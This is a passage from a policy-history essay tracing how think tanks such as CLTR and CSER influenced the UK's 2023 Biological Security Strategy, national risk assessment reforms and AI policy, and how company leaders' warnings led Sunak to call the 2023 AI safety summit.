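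The idea of reporting to Parliament also came from outside CLTR and the two university centres. The committee credited it to Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a foreign policy institute, with support from Filippa Lentzos and Michael Goodman of King's College London. Ministers needed little persuading that something was wrong. Mordaunt had told the committee that the Cabinet Office should not allow departments "to mark their own homework". Three months before *Future Proof* came out, ministers told the committee in their reply that urgent work on where responsibility should lie was already under way. The government would very probably have appointed a lead minister without the advisers.

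*Future Proof* and the Joint Committee had both called for a National Centre for Biosecurity, and Hobson and colleagues cited both when they proposed a national coordinating body in March 2022. Their body would have had a steering committee, working groups on new technologies and an office for dealing with industry and researchers. The strategy contains no such centre. The government chose a less ambitious arrangement, a minister and a small unit, which was cheaper and left departments in charge of their own work.

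Rose and colleagues were also "especially delighted" by a new external advisory board on chemical, biological and radiological threats. They took it to be the independent audit function that *Future Proof* had recommended in its "three lines of defence" plan. This seems generous, because an auditor is normally independent of the person under audit. Under the government's arrangements, the senior official in charge of the strategy appoints a group of departmental scientists, who convene the board, and the board then advises that official and the minister. The board could still be useful, but it differs considerably from what the 2021 report described.

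The advisers have a stronger claim to credit for the UK Biosecurity Leadership Council, the forum through which the government promised to consult companies and academics. Rose and colleagues traced the idea to evidence that Nelson, O'Brien and colleagues sent to the Joint Committee's first inquiry in 2019. Bostrom (2020) used the same name in *Integrated Review*, a submission to the government in September 2020. He wanted a council "modelled after the UK Synthetic Biology Leadership Council", an existing body, and a liaison officer to build links among scientists, companies, the police and the intelligence agencies. *Future Proof* costed both proposals the following year.

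The Joint Committee had the 2019 evidence, but none of its 15 recommendations mentions a leadership council. The official summary of the 2022 replies records only a general wish for more forums that involve outside experts. The distinctive name therefore appears three times in the advisers' papers and then in the strategy, with no other obvious source. Of the four proposals, this is the one whose adoption the advisers are most likely to have caused.

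Even so, Whitehall already had at least one leadership council, and officials who wanted to consult the biotechnology industry might well have set up another with a similar name anyway. The purpose also changed. Bostrom had in mind a meeting point for everyone concerned with biosecurity, whereas the UK Government described a way to talk with industry about "proportionate and pro-innovation approaches to risk management", and left out the liaison officer. The advisers may have supplied the name and basic design while officials decided the council's purpose.

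Two smaller recommendations overlap in a similar way. Rose and colleagues correctly said they had recommended regular exercises and an implementation plan, but the Joint Committee had also asked for both, in more detail. It wanted a table-top exercise at least once a year, a large one every three years, and a plan that gave a timescale, a responsible team and a budget for each commitment. The strategy commits the government to "regular" exercises but sets no frequency, and its plan sorts commitments into short, medium and long term. CLTR and its co-authors found that too vague and asked for proper milestones by September 2023.

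### Metagenomic surveillance and synthesis screening

Metagenomics, the technology behind *Future Proof*'s proposed prize, features prominently in the strategy. The UK Health Security Agency was to plan a National Biosurveillance Network, which would first join up existing systems and later add "unbiased metagenomic approaches" that could detect an unknown pathogen. The first of three scientific "missions" was to increase investment in metagenomics.

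The advisers had pressed for this for years. Bostrom wanted the National Health Service to use metagenomic tests across the country within five years. *Future Proof* and Nelson's evidence to the Lords then made the case for such testing in 2021. The Joint Committee's recommendations ask for evidence on "disease surveillance mechanisms" without specifying metagenomic testing or any other method.

But many other people wanted more sequencing by 2022, because the pandemic had made Britain very good at it. In one week that April, British laboratories sequenced about 70,000 coronavirus genomes. Before the pandemic, Public Health England sequenced around 50,000 genomes of all kinds in a year. By February 2022, Britain had supplied a quarter of the coronavirus genomes in the main international database. According to the UK Government's summary, respondents to the call for evidence often discussed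 genomic surveillance when they wrote about investment. Three public agencies were already studying metagenomics, and the Food Standards Agency had a pilot for foodborne disease.

The advisers may have helped officials to see the value of searching a sample for anything unusual, rather than only sequencing a known virus, but their influence is hard to separate from that of the scientists who had just spent two years sequencing Covid-19. The final text also differs from what the advisers wanted. It has no prize and no date for nationwide use, and it gives far more attention to sewage and air monitoring than to hospital patients like the one *Future Proof* described.

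Of all their proposals, the advisers pushed hardest for DNA synthesis screening and got the least on it. A company that makes DNA to order can check whether the sequence belongs to a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. A laboratory can avoid these checks by buying a benchtop machine and making the DNA itself. Bostrom said the government should require screening, including of imported orders. He also wanted the government to push "discreetly" for a system in which a few licensed firms make DNA as a service and access to the machines is restricted. *Future Proof* called for similar measures the following year.

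In the strategy, the UK Government promised to work through the new leadership council to agree "a proportionate approach towards security-conscious ways of working" with industry and academics. It said this "could include incentivising DNA sequence and customer screening", as well as requirements for people who sell or operate benchtop machines. Ministers had committed to discussions, but not to screening itself.

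The match is good in one respect, because the text covers orders, customers and benchtop devices. A specialist would raise these points, so someone who knew the subject must have included them. But specialists also worked in government and industry. Some DNA companies already screened orders voluntarily through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose guidelines Bostrom recommended. Respondents to the call for evidence had also said that wider access to DNA synthesis needed regulatory oversight. The Joint Committee's 15 recommendations do not mention the subject.

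Rose and colleagues cited screening as an example of what was missing, not as one of the commitments that reflected their advice. They asked ministers to commit formally to "pursuing regulatory options" for both companies and benchtop machines. The advisers presumably lacked real power over the text, or they would have removed the words "could include".

### Every mention of AI

AI appears in nine places in the strategy:

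- A list of facts near the beginning records that companies founded on AI had 18 drugs in clinical trials in October 2022, up from none in 2020.
- The section on opportunities presents Britain's AI sector as a source of new tests, vaccines and treatments.
- A case study describes AlphaFold, the system with which DeepMind, a London AI company, predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins.
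- The section on responsible innovation lists uses of AI in medicine and biology, including drug discovery and gene editing.
- The same section warns that robotics, machine learning and AI have made automated biology possible, "creating new cyberbiosecurity risk".
- The section on vaccines and treatments welcomes machine learning as a way to design them.
- AI for analysing health data is on a list of British scientific strengths.
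- AI is also among the fields in which Britain may need more skilled people.
- The glossary defines AI.

Only the sentence about automated biology presents AI as a danger. Cyberbiosecurity usually means protecting the computers and data that biology depends on, for example from people who steal genetic data or tamper with laboratory machines. The term could also cover an automated laboratory that does dangerous work for someone who lacks the skill to do it by hand, but the UK Government did not say so. The footnotes cite articles from 2018 and 2019, before most of the advisers' papers and well before ChatGPT. The measures that follow in that section cover research funding, guidance for universities and DNA orders, but not AI.

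The AlphaFold case study also touches on AI risk. It says that before releasing the system, DeepMind consulted more than 30 experts in fields including biosecurity and bioethics to "minimise potential risks". This implies that an AI model for biology might carry risks, but the case study does not say what they were. Its main point is that a British company had given scientists a useful tool.

The same section on responsible innovation contains the phrase "potentially extreme risks", which sounds like CLTR. The phrase refers to scientific advances in general, and the examples that follow are cheap DNA and the growing number of people with the skills for dangerous experiments. *Future Proof*'s biosecurity chapter covers the same danger, and neither text suggests that an AI system might help someone make a weapon.

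The strategy may say so little about AI because officials wrote much of it before ministers became interested in the subject. Its figure on drug trials dates from October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and officials had hoped to publish that autumn. They may also have considered AI-assisted weapons in classified work. Still, they had more than six months to add a paragraph. Sunak had announced the AI safety summit only days before the strategy came out, but neither the strategy nor the press release mentions the summit. Officials working on biology and officials working on AI seem to have been working separately.

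The drug figure came from the *State of AI Report 2022*, by the investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth. Later the same month the government named Hogarth as chair of its new AI taskforce. The connection seems minor, because officials had used his report for an optimistic figure about new medicines.

### AI in the advisers' own submissions

The advisers' submissions on the strategy say very little about AI risk, although they would be an obvious place to find it if the advisers had used biosecurity to bring the subject into government. Bostrom is best known for *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, but he limited his 2020 submission to biological threats. It mentions machine learning once, as a way to work out who had engineered a pathogen.

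Hobson and colleagues mentioned AI in their main text only in a quotation from the World Health Organization, which lists it with chemistry, nanotechnology and neuroscience as a field converging with the life sciences. In their endnotes, they cited a framework for tracking the evolution of AI and a paper, co-written by Jess Whittlestone, on early warning signs of transformative progress in AI. They used both to support a recommendation that officials regularly consult a wide range of experts about new biological technologies. They were using research on AI to improve biosecurity, whereas the theory about biosecurity experts and AI would lead one to expect the opposite.

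Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was one of the authors. A month earlier he had signed the paper on the resilience strategy, which had a separate passage on AI. He and his colleagues evidently thought that AI did not belong in an answer about biology, or that the Cabinet Office would not want it there. Other respondents seem to have felt the same. The UK Government's summary of all 61 replies mentions AI once, as an example of a field whose researchers need more training in how others could misuse their work.

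Rose and colleagues had less excuse for saying little about AI, since they wrote in June 2023, when it was in the news every day. They too mentioned it once, in brackets, as an example of fast-moving technology. In several pages on what was missing from the strategy, they asked for money, milestones, firmer rules on DNA and more work on measures such as distancing, but for nothing on AI. CLTR published its report on AI and biological weapons only four months later, so the biosecurity team may already have been thinking about the subject, but it did not yet treat the gap on AI as a fault in the government's plan.

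A different account is possible only for the roundtables, where Nelson or Millett may have raised AI with the Biological Security team and officials may have remembered it later. But if they did raise it, there is almost no sign of it in the strategy, and the advisers did not claim that it had influenced the document, though they were quick to claim credit for other things.

The strategy is good evidence that by mid-2023 CLTR's biosecurity staff had a working relationship with the Cabinet Office, close enough for private discussions before publication and a quotation on the day. It is fair evidence of their influence on the leadership council, and weaker evidence of their influence on metagenomics and screening. But it would be wrong to say that the strategy brought AI risk into government. A good reputation on biology might have made officials more willing to listen to CLTR on AI, but the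 evidence for that would have to come from what its AI team was doing with other officials at the time. As far as the published record shows, the biosecurity team used its access to talk about biosecurity.

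## Advice on AI policy and national risk assessment, 2021 to 2023

While CLTR's biosecurity team worked on the Biological Security Strategy, other people at the same three organisations were raising AI with the government separately from biosecurity. Some wanted to change how Whitehall manages risks of every kind, including AI, floods and solar storms. Others advised the Ministry of Defence, Parliament and officials working on technology specifically about AI.

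### Three lines of defence

In 2021 each government department planned for its own risks, and nobody in Whitehall could make it prove that its emergency plans were adequate. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office team that compiled the National Security Risk Assessment, had what its director, Roger Hargreaves, called a "refereeing role". But it had no formal power to audit a department's preparations or question its plans, according to the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee. Hargreaves said he was "pretty sure" that departments cleared their risk assessments with their own secretaries of state.

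Ord, in *Three lines of defence*, his written evidence to the committee of January 2021, borrowed a remedy from the private sector. Many companies, including banks, give three separate groups of people the jobs of managing a risk, checking on the managers and auditing the whole arrangement. Ord applied this to government as follows:

| Line | Who | Job | Staff | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
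| First | Eight "risk ownership units" inside departments | Manage extreme risks day to day | Two to six each | £2.08 million |
| Second | A senior official with an Office for Risk Management | Hold departments to account | 11 | £999,000 |
| Third | A legally independent National Extreme Risks Institute | Audit the system and give advice | 13 | £1.02 million |

The first reforms would cost a further £4.14 million a year. Ord told the committee that philanthropists might contribute about £5 million and that about 20 experts were interested in leading or working in the new bodies. This made the plan cheaper and quicker to carry out, and it also meant that the people proposing an independent auditor already had candidates and donors in mind for it.

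AI was one of eight subjects that would each have their own unit. Three officials in the business department would promote AI safety research, track the technology's progress and bring technical experts into government. The biosecurity unit would have six officials. In the fund for first reforms, however, Ord set aside £2.19 million for AI and only £318,000 for biosecurity, which would pay for one liaison officer with a small budget. The cases for the AI and biosecurity units did not depend on each other.

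In the January plan, the senior official was to be a Deputy National Security Adviser. *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach* (Ord, 2021), the working paper version published later that year, changed the post to a Chief Risk Officer. The officer would assign each risk to a minister, hold that minister to account for it and check that departments' plans were fit for purpose. They would also assess how likely each risk was and how vulnerable the country was to it. To protect the officer from political pressure, Ord wanted them to report both to the Cabinet Secretary, who heads the civil service, and to an oversight committee under the head of the independent institute.

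The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, CLTR and Ord's institute gave three reasons for the post in their joint paper of February 2022. Urgent business crowds out preparation for disasters that may never happen, nobody checks whether departments have prepared for their risks, and no single person is clearly responsible in the first days of an unfamiliar emergency. The officer would not need to be an expert on any one risk. The case for the post applied well to AI because in 2021 two departments shared responsibility for AI policy and neither had a plan for the kind of AI disaster Ord feared.

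There are two serious objections to the Chief Risk Officer. The first is that British ministers answer to Parliament and the prime minister, so an official who held them to account would have authority only while the prime minister supported it. The second is funding. Sir Oliver Letwin, who later endorsed *Future Proof*, told the committee that even a minister for resilience would be "starved of funds", because no such minister would have the rank to challenge the chancellor over something that was not happening. An official with ten staff would presumably find it even harder to get money. Letwin preferred an independent body with powers set out in law.

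### What the Lords and the government did with the plan

In December 2021 the Lords committee recommended an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a "Government Chief Risk Officer", the title Ord had used for a different job. The committee's officer would run a body outside the departments that set standards and audited preparations, combining the oversight and audit that Ord had kept apart. The committee also wanted the Civil Contingencies Secretariat to keep producing the risk assessment, a task Ord had wanted to give to the new official. In their paper two months later, the advisers praised the committee's work but called a clear distinction between oversight and independent review "fundamental".

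The committee held a session on AI with four witnesses: Stephen Cave of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, Simon Beard of CSER, Caroline Gorski of Rolls-Royce and John Thornhill of the *Financial Times*. All four thought international efforts to deal with the risks of AI were valuable. Beard was the only witness from one of the three organisations. The committee's report had separate boxes on biological security, climate change, severe space weather, Covid-19, a volcanic eruption and a damaged reservoir, but not on AI.

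Some of the committee's general findings still applied to AI. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, had warned the committee about the "velocity" of a risk, meaning how fast it can go from unlikely to likely. The committee recommended that officials reassess fast-moving risks more often than others. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, also told the committee about a new Cabinet Office unit that would study emerging technologies. There were no plans to use the unit's findings in the national risk assessment. Officials in the unit might therefore have noticed rapid progress in AI without changing the assessment, which colleagues elsewhere in the Cabinet Office compiled.

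The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks*, published in March 2022, begins by saying that the government "agrees with the spirit" of the report. Ministers accepted the need for a stronger centre but did not appoint a Chief Risk Officer. The Resilience Framework of December 2022 covered emergencies of every kind and had no separate programme for AI. It mattered for AI mainly because it distinguished acute risks from chronic ones, and officials would soon classify AI as a chronic risk.

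In a Lords debate the following month, recorded by Parallel Parliament, the minister said the Cabinet Office now had a separate unit for COBRA, the government's emergency committee, and a resilience directorate that would identify risks and work with departments on them. This was some of what Ord wanted from his second line, but without the independent audit. In the same debate, a member of the committee said planning was inadequate for "generational risks", naming climate change and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Peers were evidently still thinking about advanced AI a year after their report, which had given it little space.

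That government did not adopt the structure the advisers had proposed. In spring 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was briefing the Labour Party, then in opposition, on a plan based on the same three lines.

### The five-year horizon and chronic risks

Founders Pledge told donors in August 2023 that CLTR had contributed to two changes in the National Security Risk Assessment: extending its time horizon from two years to five and adding an exercise to identify chronic risks. Both changes were real, but the description is too generous in each case.

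Officials still assess malicious acts over two years rather than five. The five-year horizon therefore covers a laboratory leak but not the deliberate release of an engineered virus or a cyberattack by someone using AI. The reform left out much of the misuse that worried CLTR.

Many others had called for a longer horizon. Vallance, who reviewed the assessment before ministers approved it, told peers, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." Lord Harris, who chaired the National Preparedness Commission, and Carina Fearnley of University College London also criticised the short horizon. Hargreaves defended the two-year limit to the Lords committee, saying that longer periods brought more uncertainty. The government had already promised in March 2021 to review the method.

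The committee then recommended a five-year horizon for the assessment as a whole, and an additional 15-year assessment for chronic and unlikely risks. In February 2022, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and its partners asked only for a horizon "well beyond two years". The figure that officials chose matches the Lords' recommendation. CLTR may have helped to keep up the pressure, but the chief scientific adviser did not need CLTR to convince him.

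In 2021 officials described the existing assessment as covering both chronic and acute risks, so it is also misleading to say that the government added chronic risks. The committee found that the assessment's two-year horizon made slow-building dangers look less serious than they were, and the government responded by assessing chronic risks separately. CLTR did have a documented part in that work, with both its AI and its biosecurity specialists contributing to its six commentaries on the drafts. But it sent those in spring 2024, months after Founders Pledge had credited it with the change.

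### AI in the 2023 National Risk Register

The government's National Risk Register, published in August 2023, described AI as a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. AI therefore had no worst-case scenario of its own and no scores for likelihood and impact. Its examples of possible harm from AI were an increase in misinformation and disinformation and, if Britain handled the technology badly, a loss of economic competitiveness.

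Neither slower economic growth nor false information comes close to what CLTR meant by an extreme risk. Slower growth is not a security emergency, and officials could have worried about false information without advice from specialists in existential risk. The classified assessment may have gone further. But by August ministers had already announced a taskforce on advanced AI and a summit on its dangers, so the public register was behind government policy. If the advisers had brought AI into national security mainly by reforming the risk assessment, we would expect the register to have been ahead of policy.

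### The National AI Strategy and the defence strategy

Advice on AI itself seems to have had an earlier effect. In the National AI Strategy of September 2021, ministers acknowledged the long-term risk of AGI that does not share human goals and gave the Office for AI the job of coordinating work across government to assess it. On the same day, Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted Ord in a speech to the United Nations, though it was mainly about climate change. Writing for CSER five days later, Maas and colleagues welcomed both events and offered to help with the work.

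Ministers wrote the strategy before ChatGPT existed, so ChatGPT cannot have prompted what they wrote. In 2021, few people outside a small research community were warning governments about AGI. The most active in Britain were CSER, CLTR and the Future of Humanity Institute. The advisers, or people close to them, therefore quite likely influenced the passage. But it committed the government to very little, since officials could fulfil a promise to coordinate assessments by holding meetings. Most of the strategy was about economic growth.

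The Ministry of Defence published its AI strategy in June 2022. According to Founders Pledge, CLTR advised the ministry, and many of its recommendations appeared in the text. Founders Pledge's main example is that the strategy "explicitly mentions AI as a potential extreme risk". This match is closer than most because CLTR had adopted "extreme risk" as its signature term. But the Lords report had used the term in its title six months earlier, so officials could have taken it from there.

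More precise proposals give a better test, and Ord had listed several in January 2021. One was a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which *Future Proof* repeated. Ord argued that automation made an accidental launch more likely without bringing comparable benefits. The ministry promised instead that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. This would allow the military to use an AI system to warn of incoming missiles as long as the prime minister decided how to respond, which Ord's proposal would have ruled out. The United States made a similar commitment to human control that October, so the British one may also have reflected discussions among allies.

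Ord also wanted a Defence Software Safety Authority to regulate military systems that used AI. Its staff would ask, for example, what would happen if every system of one type failed at once, or whether a product designed for civilians could withstand an enemy trying to deceive it. Officials who argued for buying an experimental system would be personally accountable for it throughout its life. Ord put the cost at £538,000 a year. By June *Future Proof* had raised the figure to £5 million, which suggests the first estimate was very rough. The ministry's strategy did not create the authority.

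CLTR probably helped the Ministry of Defence describe the danger, but had less success getting it to accept limits on what it could build. The ministry had its own reasons to study AI, because Britain's rivals and allies were all doing so, and it would have published a strategy without outside advice.

### Advice on AI before and after ChatGPT

The AI team at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) also advised on civilian policy, and CLTR lists three pieces of its AI work from 2022. On 8 August it sent evidence to the Future of Compute Review, a government study of Britain's need for computing power. On 22 September it published a set of AI policy proposals. On 28 November, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, it gave written evidence to the House of Commons inquiry into the governance of AI.

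The evidence on computing power followed from an argument Ord had made to the Lords. Most breakthroughs in machine learning needed more computing power than universities could afford, so researchers were leaving for companies. Ord said this left too much research serving short-term aims, such as getting people to click on advertisements, and too little going into safety or work of wider benefit. Free computing power would keep some of those researchers in universities, where they could also train the next generation. The proposal could appeal to a minister who cared mainly about economic growth, which may be why it was among the more practical of the advisers' ideas.

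The date of the Commons evidence shows that CLTR was not simply following public excitement about chatbots, though the evidence does not show that ministers were listening. CLTR published three papers of policy proposals on the same day in September 2022, one each on AI, biosecurity and risk management, which shows how separately its teams worked.

By the following summer the AI team had a much larger audience. In August, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) published *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, a joint paper by CLTR and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute. They wrote that the UK was "inadequately resilient" to AI risks, despite the government's ambition to lead the world in reducing them, and warned that further delay would lead to either widespread harm or widespread fear.

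The framework offered to policymakers groups AI risks by when they arise in a system's life. Some arise while developers design, train and test the system, some when people first use it, and others only after it has spread widely through society. For instance, a system might give dangerous instructions during testing, whereas a gradual loss of trust in the news could take years. This approach helps officials see that testing a model before its release cannot address every problem. It can include both ordinary and extreme harms.

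The Turing Institute's involvement probably mattered as much as the paper's contents. Its security centre worked on emerging technology for people in national security, who might have been wary of a small think tank known for its interest in human extinction. But the paper came out five months after the government's white paper on regulating AI and two months after Sunak announced the summit. Officials already took AI risk seriously by then, so the paper could only influence how they thought about it.

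### Jess Whittlestone's doubts

Jess Whittlestone, one of the paper's authors, led CLTR's work on AI. She studied mathematics and philosophy, completed a doctorate in behavioural science and began working on AI policy in 2018. By 2023 she was spending much of her time advising officials on the technical side of AI policy, according to a TIME profile published before the summit.

Whittlestone's main advice was that the government should not rely on companies' promises. In July the White House had persuaded several AI companies to make voluntary commitments on safety. She thought these were a good start but wanted the summit to move towards real oversight, "not just relying on pinky promises from companies". She was also sceptical of companies' claims that society would soon see great benefits if governments let them carry on.

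She told TIME that extreme risks, her own subject, were getting much more attention and that she was "almost worrying that that's gone too far". She thought British policymakers were paying too little attention to inequality, disinformation, damage to democracy and the concentration of power, and she urged officials to involve specialists in AI ethics around the summit. She had also co-written a paper arguing that dividing AI risks into near-term and long-term was unhelpful.

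With the word "almost", Whittlestone stopped short of saying that extreme risks were exaggerated. She had not changed her mind either, since the AI chapter of *Future Proof*, to which she contributed, had already included harms to society of this kind. By 2023 ministers had taken up one part of that agenda much faster than the rest. If CLTR had been directing the change, the result would presumably have been closer to what Whittlestone, its head of AI policy, wanted. Her remark suggests that other people or events had more influence than she did.

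### AI specialists and biosecurity specialists

Almost all of the direct advice on AI came from people who specialised in AI. Whittlestone had worked on AI policy for two years before CLTR existed. None of her co-authors on the Turing paper (Ardi Janjeva, Nikhil Mulani, Rosamund Powell and Shahar Avin, an AI researcher at CSER) belonged to CLTR's biosecurity team. The plan for three lines of defence came from Ord, a philosopher, who drew on work by Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon on how the government manages risk.

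The biosecurity specialists contributed at most indirectly. Piers Millett, for example, told the Lords committee that officials can focus so much on how likely a disaster is that they forget some unlikely ones are too damaging to ignore. He was talking about risk assessment in general, but his argument applies to AI as much as to a pandemic, and his work on biological weapons may have given it more weight.

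Covid-19 helped the AI advisers more than any biologist did. Ord and *Future Proof* both relied on its lesson about unfamiliar dangers, which Ord could teach without special knowledge of viruses.

The Ministry of Defence and the Office for AI were already working on AI, so they had an obvious reason to consult Whittlestone, who had studied it for years. CLTR's reputation in biosecurity may also have made some officials more willing to listen to her.

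## Why Downing Street changed its view of AI in spring 2023

At the end of March 2023, ministers thought it was too early to regulate systems like ChatGPT, which they hoped would make Britain richer. Ten weeks later, Sunak announced an international summit on the dangers of AI. CLTR's AI team had been advising officials since well before then, so its advice does not easily explain why the change came in those weeks. Warnings from the heads of AI companies explain the timing better, although much of the evidence for this comes from Sunak, who now advises Anthropic and Microsoft.

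### The March white paper

On 29 March 2023, the UK government published its plan for regulating AI in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ministers set out five principles, such as fairness and transparency, for existing regulators to apply, and proposed no new law at first. In a separate case study on the large language models behind chatbots, they concluded that specific rules for these models would be "premature" and might stifle innovation. At most, they suggested that developers might one day have to report models over a certain size.

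Ministers' hypothetical examples of harm from AI were mostly small in scale: a chatbot recommending a dangerous activity, a lender's software treating people differently because of their race, and hackers with little skill using a language model to run email scams. But ministers also planned a central team to watch for risks that no single regulator covers, including unlikely but very damaging ones "such as existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence or AI biosecurity risks".

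That half-sentence is closer to the advisers' interests than anything in the Biological Security Strategy, which came out almost eleven weeks later and did not mention AI-assisted weapons. The half-sentence mentions the two subjects of *Future Proof* together and implies that AI could itself create a biosecurity risk, which *Future Proof* had not implied. In CSER's response to the white paper, a researcher called the plan "encouraging" and looked forward to advising the government on it.

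It is unclear who suggested the wording. CLTR's policy proposals of the previous September had covered both subjects. The Office for AI's 2021 promise to assess the risk from AGI did not concern biology, so the reference to biosecurity was probably newer. It was one line in an explanatory box, and ministers wrote immediately afterwards that their approach meant "tolerating a certain degree of risk". Some officials evidently knew the argument about catastrophe by March, but the government gave it little weight.

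### An open letter and money for a taskforce

Elon Musk and other prominent people in technology had just called for a pause in AI development in an open letter. The International Business Times' *British government announces £100 million investment into new AI Taskforce* mentioned the letter among the "deeper concerns" about AI. The letter and the white paper were reported together, as in Politico's 29 March headline "UK goes light-touch on AI as Elon Musk sounds the alarm" (cited in Institute for Government, 2023).

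Ministers do not seem to have changed course because of the letter. Their next big step was to fund a Foundation Model Taskforce, which they had first announced in March. (A foundation model is a large AI model that people can adapt to many uses.) In February, Adrian Joseph of BT, a member of the government's AI Council, had told MPs that Britain was in an "AI arms race" and should invest in its own language models, according to Tech Monitor. He feared losing out to large technology companies and possibly to China.

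On 24 April the government gave the taskforce £100 million. Its announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, said the money would go on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. It also said AI could triple national productivity growth. Officials modelled the taskforce on the one that had bought Covid-19 vaccines because they wanted the same speed and access to the prime minister. Biological threats were not a reason for the choice.

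The UK government's April announcement already mentioned safety. In it, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said Britain could develop no greater capability than making these systems safe and reliable, but her reason was that the public and businesses would then trust AI enough to use it. By June, when ministers named Ian Hogarth as chair of the taskforce, safety research came first. The government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* said the taskforce would "lead vital AI safety research" while also seizing the opportunities. The taskforce had the same budget and was still working on the same technology, so the emphasis probably changed between late April and mid-June.

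### The meeting, the statement and the summit

On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement published the same day, is the only detailed account from the time. According to the statement, they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", along with voluntary safety measures and international cooperation. The three men agreed to work with the taskforce. Sunak said Britain was well placed to lead the international discussion, but the statement does not mention a summit.

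Six days later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside dangers "such as pandemics and nuclear war". More than 350 scientists and industry leaders had signed it, according to Hayward (2023) in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*. Writing the next day, Hayward still described the British government as "keenly light touch".

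Sunak announced the summit in Washington on 7 June. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) opens the case for it with the previous week's warning that AI could endanger humanity "in similar ways to pandemics or nuclear weapons". It then lists other recent discussions, including the G7 summit in Hiroshima and the meeting with the three company heads, and includes approving quotations from Hassabis and Amodei.

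Sunak now spoke about the worst risks of AI himself and wanted other governments to discuss them, but ministers did not withdraw the white paper or propose a law on advanced AI. In October he was still saying that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate".

### What Sunak and others remember

Sunak gave his fullest account of the decision in 2026, in *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of the podcast Tools and Weapons, whose host, Brad Smith, is a senior executive at Microsoft. He said "a particular moment" had led to the summit, his meeting with the three company heads. They had come to tell him that AI was improving faster than even they had expected and that political leaders needed to prepare for the risks. He thought about it overnight and told his team the next day, "We need to do something about this." He gave a shorter account to the New York Times that May, recalling that the pace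 "was surprising even to them" (reprinted in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026).

Two people with knowledge of the meeting had given a different version the year before, in TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). They said the meeting began with polite conversation about the economy, and that Sunak then surprised his visitors by raising the risks himself. He asked why they had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and invited them to a summit Britain was already planning for November.

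Neither version fits all the documents. The declaration can only be the extinction statement, which the Center for AI Safety had not yet published on 24 May. Organisers collect signatures before they publish, so the company heads may have already signed it and Sunak may have known. Or the two witnesses may have confused this conversation with a later one. Sunak's dates are also imprecise. He remembered proposing the summit in "early '23" and wanting it within six months, but the meeting that supposedly inspired it was at the end of May.

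The disagreement about the summit matters more. If Britain was already planning it on 24 May, as TIME's sources said, the meeting cannot have given Sunak the idea. The joint statement slightly supports Sunak's account because it didn't mention a summit, and a government that had already settled on one had an obvious chance to announce it or hint at it that day. But the government may have been waiting for support from Washington, which Sunak later described as "very helpful".

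Sunak has also described the meeting more modestly. Before he could take a paid post at Anthropic, he had to apply to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which vets former ministers' jobs. He told the committee that he had met Amodei at a "roundtable event" with other business leaders and never one-to-one, according to its *Business Appointment Application* (2025). The committee concluded that his dealings with Anthropic had been limited. On the podcast, he described the same event as a turning point, held in the room where ministers had decided to go to war. The two accounts are compatible, but Sunak had a reason to play the meeting down when he applied in 2025, whereas he was telling a story on the podcast in 2026 about how he had come to lead the world on AI safety.

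The warnings also seem to have begun earlier than Sunak's story suggests. For *The silent coup*, an article in the New Statesman, Dunn (2026) interviewed dozens of current and former officials and advisers. He reports that Henry de Zoete, an adviser who arrived in Downing Street in 2022, told Simon Case, the head of the civil service, that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had warned the White House that they did not fully understand what their models were doing. De Zoete arranged for the British government to get the same briefing. Early in 2023, Altman also played Sunak a convincing fake of his own voice. Most of Dunn's sources are anonymous, and his dates are vague. But if he is broadly right, Sunak had been hearing from the companies for months before 24 May.

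### Warnings from the companies

Sunak, TIME's sources and Dunn's sources disagree about a good deal, but they all say that AI company leaders talked to Sunak about danger shortly before he acted. The joint statement confirms that they discussed existential threats. This is stronger evidence of influence than CLTR has for any of its advice, because Sunak made the decision and has named the people who persuaded him.

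The National (2023) described Hassabis as influential in Downing Street and reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had accused him of promoting doom-laden views of AI. Others worried about "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves and keep out smaller rivals. The companies' possible self-interest is a good reason to doubt their advice, but Sunak could still have believed it.

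In TIME's account, Sunak was already worried when the meeting began, which is a bigger problem for this explanation. His concern might have come from the companies' previous briefings or from the news, which had been full of AI since the release of ChatGPT. He had studied and worked in California and may not have needed much persuading.

### Public statements by scientists

Many people at the time thought the extinction statement had changed Sunak's mind. On the day the summit was announced, Sanchez Graells (2023) wrote in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation* that claims of an existential threat "seem to have jolted" the prime minister into action. The press release supports this view, since officials put the statement first in their case for the summit. Sunak was still using its language at Bletchley in November, when he said that AI could pose a risk "on a scale like pandemics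 and nuclear war", as reported in The Week's *When Rishi met Elon*.

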